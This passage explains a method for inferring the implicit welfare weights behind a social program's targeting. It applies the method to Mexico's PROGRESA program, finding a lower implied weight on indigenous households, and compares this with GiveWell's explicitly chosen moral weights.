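w × (b₁ × change in consumption + b₂ × change in child sickness + b₃ × change in missed schooling + a),

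where w is the weight on the household, each b is the value of a change in that outcome, and a is the value of enrolment whatever its measured effects. They first estimate the changes from a trial, then find the weights and values that make the program's actual ranking most likely.

They applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began paying poor families in 1997. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start first, so the researchers could estimate how much different households gained. The program ranked indigenous households well above others with similar income, size and education. But indigenous households also gained more, and weighting all households equally would have ranked them even higher. The program's ranking therefore implied a weight on indigenous households about 17% lower than on others.

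This result depends on the assumed utility curve. The main analysis uses the logarithm of consumption, so a 10% gain counts the same for every household. When Björkegren and colleagues instead counted every peso equally, the implied weight on indigenous households became higher than on others, though by much less than the ranking alone would suggest. An auditor would therefore have to choose a utility curve before judging whether the program favoured indigenous people.

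The method must also assume that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much the program values that household. For PROGRESA, these were details of the household's mix of ages and genders. If officials did care about one of those details, the estimates could be wrong. Officials designed the ranking before the trial showed who gained most, so the weights describe what the policy did, not what the officials intended.

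In 2023, the researchers asked 429 Mexican residents how they would set priorities. The program's ranking implied giving households whose head had finished middle school about half as much weight as other households, but the residents' median answer was to give them only about 6% less. The residents also cared more about children's health than the ranking implied. The choice of weights greatly affected which families came first, but replacing the program's weights with equal ones would have raised average consumption by only about 1.6%.

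Some funders instead choose their weights openly. GiveWell, which directed $397 million to health and development programs in 2024, bases its trade-offs on explicit moral values. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes how IDinsight helps GiveWell take account of what people in poverty say matters most to them, and admits that the resulting weights are imperfect and sensitive to framing. People who disagree with GiveWell's weights can look them up, whereas working out PROGRESA's weights required a trial in 506 villages.
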